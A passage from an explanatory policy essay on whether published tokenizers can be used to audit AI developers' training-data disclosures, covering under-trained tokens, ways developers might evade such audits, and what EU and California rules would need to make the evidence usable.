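An auditor would also have trouble checking Meta's disclosure for Llama 3, because most of the model's merge list was borrowed from OpenAI and reflects OpenAI's text. Meta reported that a little over 5 per cent of the training data was high-quality text in more than 30 languages other than English. The merges Meta added give an estimate of 48.5 per cent for the non-English share, because Meta was using them to fill gaps in the borrowed list.

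The same problem affects tests for particular datasets. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* lists " ForCanBeConverted" as an under-trained token in both Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Both developers started from OpenAI's list, so tracing the string to a particular collection of code would not show that Meta or Alibaba had used that collection.

Open models often reuse existing tokenizers. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, has GPT-2's vocabulary. Reuse is easy to detect, because two developers with different data would not produce the same long merge list by accident. An auditor should compare a tokenizer with older published ones before drawing any conclusion from it.

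### Can under-trained tokens measure the difference?

Under-trained tokens usually appear when a tokenizer and its model were trained on different text. That mismatch weakens an audit, but these tokens are evidence of it. Land and Bartolo counted under-trained tokens for two vocabularies that several models share, and found more in the models trained on different text from the tokenizer.

| Vocabulary | Model | Did the model train on the tokenizer's text? | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
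|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Probably | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | No | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | No | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Yes | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Yes | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 7B | No | 178 of 993 |

Pythia, a separate model trained on nearly the same data as GPT-NeoX, has a count almost as low. Individual tokens can also be informative. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, which suggests that the username appeared in GPT-2's training data but rarely or never in that of the two later models.

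The total number of under-trained tokens is only a rough gauge, because a model trained on more text will have fewer of them even if the mix of data is the same. To find out whether the developer dropped a particular source, an auditor would have to look at that source's tokens.

With an open-weights model, an auditor could pick 200 tokens that occur mainly on one forum and 200 others with similar IDs, so that both groups were about equally frequent in the tokenizer corpus. The auditor would then use the embeddings to score how under-trained each token looks. Land and Bartolo's scores for OLMo followed the training counts across ten orders of magnitude, so such scores can distinguish absent, rare and common tokens. If 150 of the forum's tokens look under-trained and only 6 of the others do, the developer probably removed most of the forum before training the model. If the two groups have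 similar scores, the forum probably stayed in the training data.

Applying a test like this to Llama could help explain the 23 per cent estimate for books. However, words typical of novels also occur on web pages, so books would be much harder to isolate than a forum with its own usernames. The auditor would also need to calibrate the scores on a model with known training data and similar training settings.

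The test can show that a developer dropped a source after building the tokenizer, but not that the developer added one. Text that was never in the tokenizer corpus has no tokens of its own to check, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. This seriously limits a disclosure audit, because an undeclared source is usually a bigger concern than a declared one that the developer left out of training.

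An auditor can only prompt a closed model, as Finke did with GPT-5. Correct answers can show that part of a source remained in the model's training data, but not how much.

### How could a developer avoid the audit?

The table below lists steps a developer might take and how each would affect the evidence. Developers have ordinary reasons for most of them, so taking one is not a sign of bad faith.

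| Step | Estimates of shares | Tests for a dataset | Tests of under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse another developer's tokenizer | Apply to the other developer's text | Apply to the other developer's text | Still work, with more faulty tokens |
| Build the tokenizer from clean text | Apply only to the clean text | Find only the clean sources | Find little if the model also trained on the clean text |
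| Hide the merge order | Become very rough | Mostly still work | Still work |
| Withhold the vocabulary | Mostly fail | Work only for strings the auditor thinks of | Need prompts and guesses |
| Read raw bytes | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Reusing a tokenizer removes the traces of a developer's own data, but the borrowed vocabulary fits the new text less well. An auditor with access to the weights can also use the vocabulary's faulty tokens to get some idea of what the new training data lacks. If the developer extends the vocabulary, as Meta did, the auditor can analyze the added merges in the usual way.

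A developer could hide undeclared data more effectively by building the tokenizer only from clean text, such as Wikipedia, licensed books and freely reusable code, then training the model on that text plus millions of undeclared web pages. The merge list would give accurate estimates for the clean text, and membership tests would correctly show that the undeclared sites were not in the tokenizer corpus. There would be few under-trained tokens, since the model had seen the clean text too. The main drawback would be poorer compression of the undeclared pages, but the loss might be small if the clean text covered the same languages and subjects. An auditor who saw only the tokenizer would have no good way to detect this.

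A developer loses little by hiding the merge order, since Sawada and Goyal found that a trained model can largely work without the merge list. They use the word "quantize" to illustrate two ways of splitting text without it. Taking the longest possible token from the left each time gives "quanti", "z" and "e", while using the fewest tokens gives "quant" and "ize". A developer could therefore publish a renumbered vocabulary with one of these rules. It would have to use the same rule in its own service, or customers' token counts would not match their bills.

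Without the merge order, the linear program has no inequalities to solve. The auditor could instead count the tokens that belong to each language or source. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, this cruder method was typically off by 9 percentage points for languages, which is accurate enough to distinguish a mostly English corpus from a multilingual one. For sources of mainly English text, it was barely better than guessing.

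Tests for a particular dataset would hold up better. Tong and colleagues' vocabulary overlap test and Jain and colleagues' score depend on which tokens exist, not on their order in the merge list. Tong and colleagues' less compute-intensive test would fail because it estimates a token's frequency from its place in that list.

Withholding the vocabulary, as Anthropic does, hides more from an auditor. The auditor can still use reported token counts to check language coverage and to confirm a suspicious string, but only if they think to test that string. For example, nobody would have thought to test the usernames that led researchers to the Reddit counting forum.

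A model that reads raw bytes has no learned vocabulary. Its 256 possible inputs are the same whatever text the developer collected, so an auditor has no merge list or rare tokens to examine and would have to rely on what the model writes. The average o200k token covers about four bytes, so reading the same text as bytes would take about four times as many steps, and comparing every position with every other would take about sixteen times as much computation. Land and Bartolo describe designs that reduce this work with special first and last layers, or by varying the amount of computation in the middle layers. They noted in 2024 that developers had not widely adopted such models.

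Other ways of learning a vocabulary would offer less protection. Hayase and colleagues think any algorithm designed to encode its training text efficiently will probably reveal something about that text.

### Is such an audit worth running?

The best argument for these audits is that they don't require the developer's cooperation. An auditor can download a public tokenizer and run most of the tests on an ordinary computer. The developer also can't easily change the evidence after publishing the tokenizer. OpenAI published o200k in May 2024, more than a year before the Commission published its form, so OpenAI can't have designed the vocabulary to match a summary it had not yet written.

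An audit of a published tokenizer also avoids part of xAI's objection to disclosure, because the developer has already released the file. The Knight Institute, which supports the California law, argued in a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about how they build their systems. Tokenizer tests let outsiders learn a little of this information without going through the company.

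An auditor can't use a tokenizer to check most of the disclosures the laws require, and the tests for particular datasets produce too many false accusations when few of the candidates were in the training data. Audits could also penalise openness, because a company that publishes its tokenizer exposes itself to challenges that a company with a private one avoids. If regulators treated a suspicious vocabulary as proof that a developer's data summary was false, more developers would probably withhold their tokenizers, and customers could no longer check token counts for themselves.

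The Llama case suggests that a large discrepancy between a tokenizer and a summary is a good reason to question the developer, but not to fine them, since they may have a good answer. The EU notice encourages providers to tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the published list. A website owner who finds unusual strings from their site in a vocabulary would have a good reason to ask, although the provider doesn't have to reply.

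### What would make the evidence usable?

The missing piece is a reliable account of how the two corpora are related. A regulator could get one by inspecting the tokenizer corpus. The auditor would rebuild the tokenizer from the text, using the developer's word-splitting rules and the same version of the software. BPE follows fixed rules, so the same inputs should produce the same merge list. In the first section's toy corpus, leaving out the forum would change the second merge from z + q to ca + t, which would reveal the omission. A smaller omission might leave the merge list unchanged, so a perfect match would not prove that the text was complete. The check is quick, since Hayase and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to build a tokenizer with 30,000 tokens from 10 gigabytes of text.

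The auditor would then have to link the tokenizer's training text to the model's. One way is to draw 1,000 documents at random from the tokenizer corpus and look for them in the pretraining corpus. If all 1,000 are there, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99.7 per cent of the tokenizer corpus is there too, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. This would rule out a tokenizer built from text that the model was never trained on, but the developer could still have built the tokenizer from clean text alone while undeclared sources made up most of the pretraining corpus. To rule that out, the auditor would have to sample the pretraining corpus as well, and an auditor with that much access could check the summary directly, with little need for the tokenizer.

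A sworn description of the tokenizer corpus would be easier to obtain. The developer would state whether it built the tokenizer or copied it, which sources it used and in what shares, how it drew the text from the pretraining corpus, and what it removed or added before training the model. An auditor could test part of this with the public merge list. If Meta had sworn that books made up 4.5 per cent of Llama's tokenizer corpus, the auditor could build several tokenizers from that mixture and run the linear program on each. The method's bias would explain the discrepancy if the estimates were near 23 per cent, but Meta would have to explain it if they were near 5 per cent.

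An auditor would still find it hard to detect a false statement about the clean-text strategy from the tokenizer. But the developer would have to lie under oath to hide the strategy, whereas now it can say nothing.

Neither law clearly entitles a regulator to such a description. The EU duty covers content used to train the model, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and a developer could argue that building a tokenizer comes before training. California's law more broadly covers "datasets used in the development" of a system, which arguably includes text used only to build the tokenizer. The EU form has an optional comments field that lists tokenization methods as an example of what providers might explain, so a provider could already describe its tokenizer corpus there.
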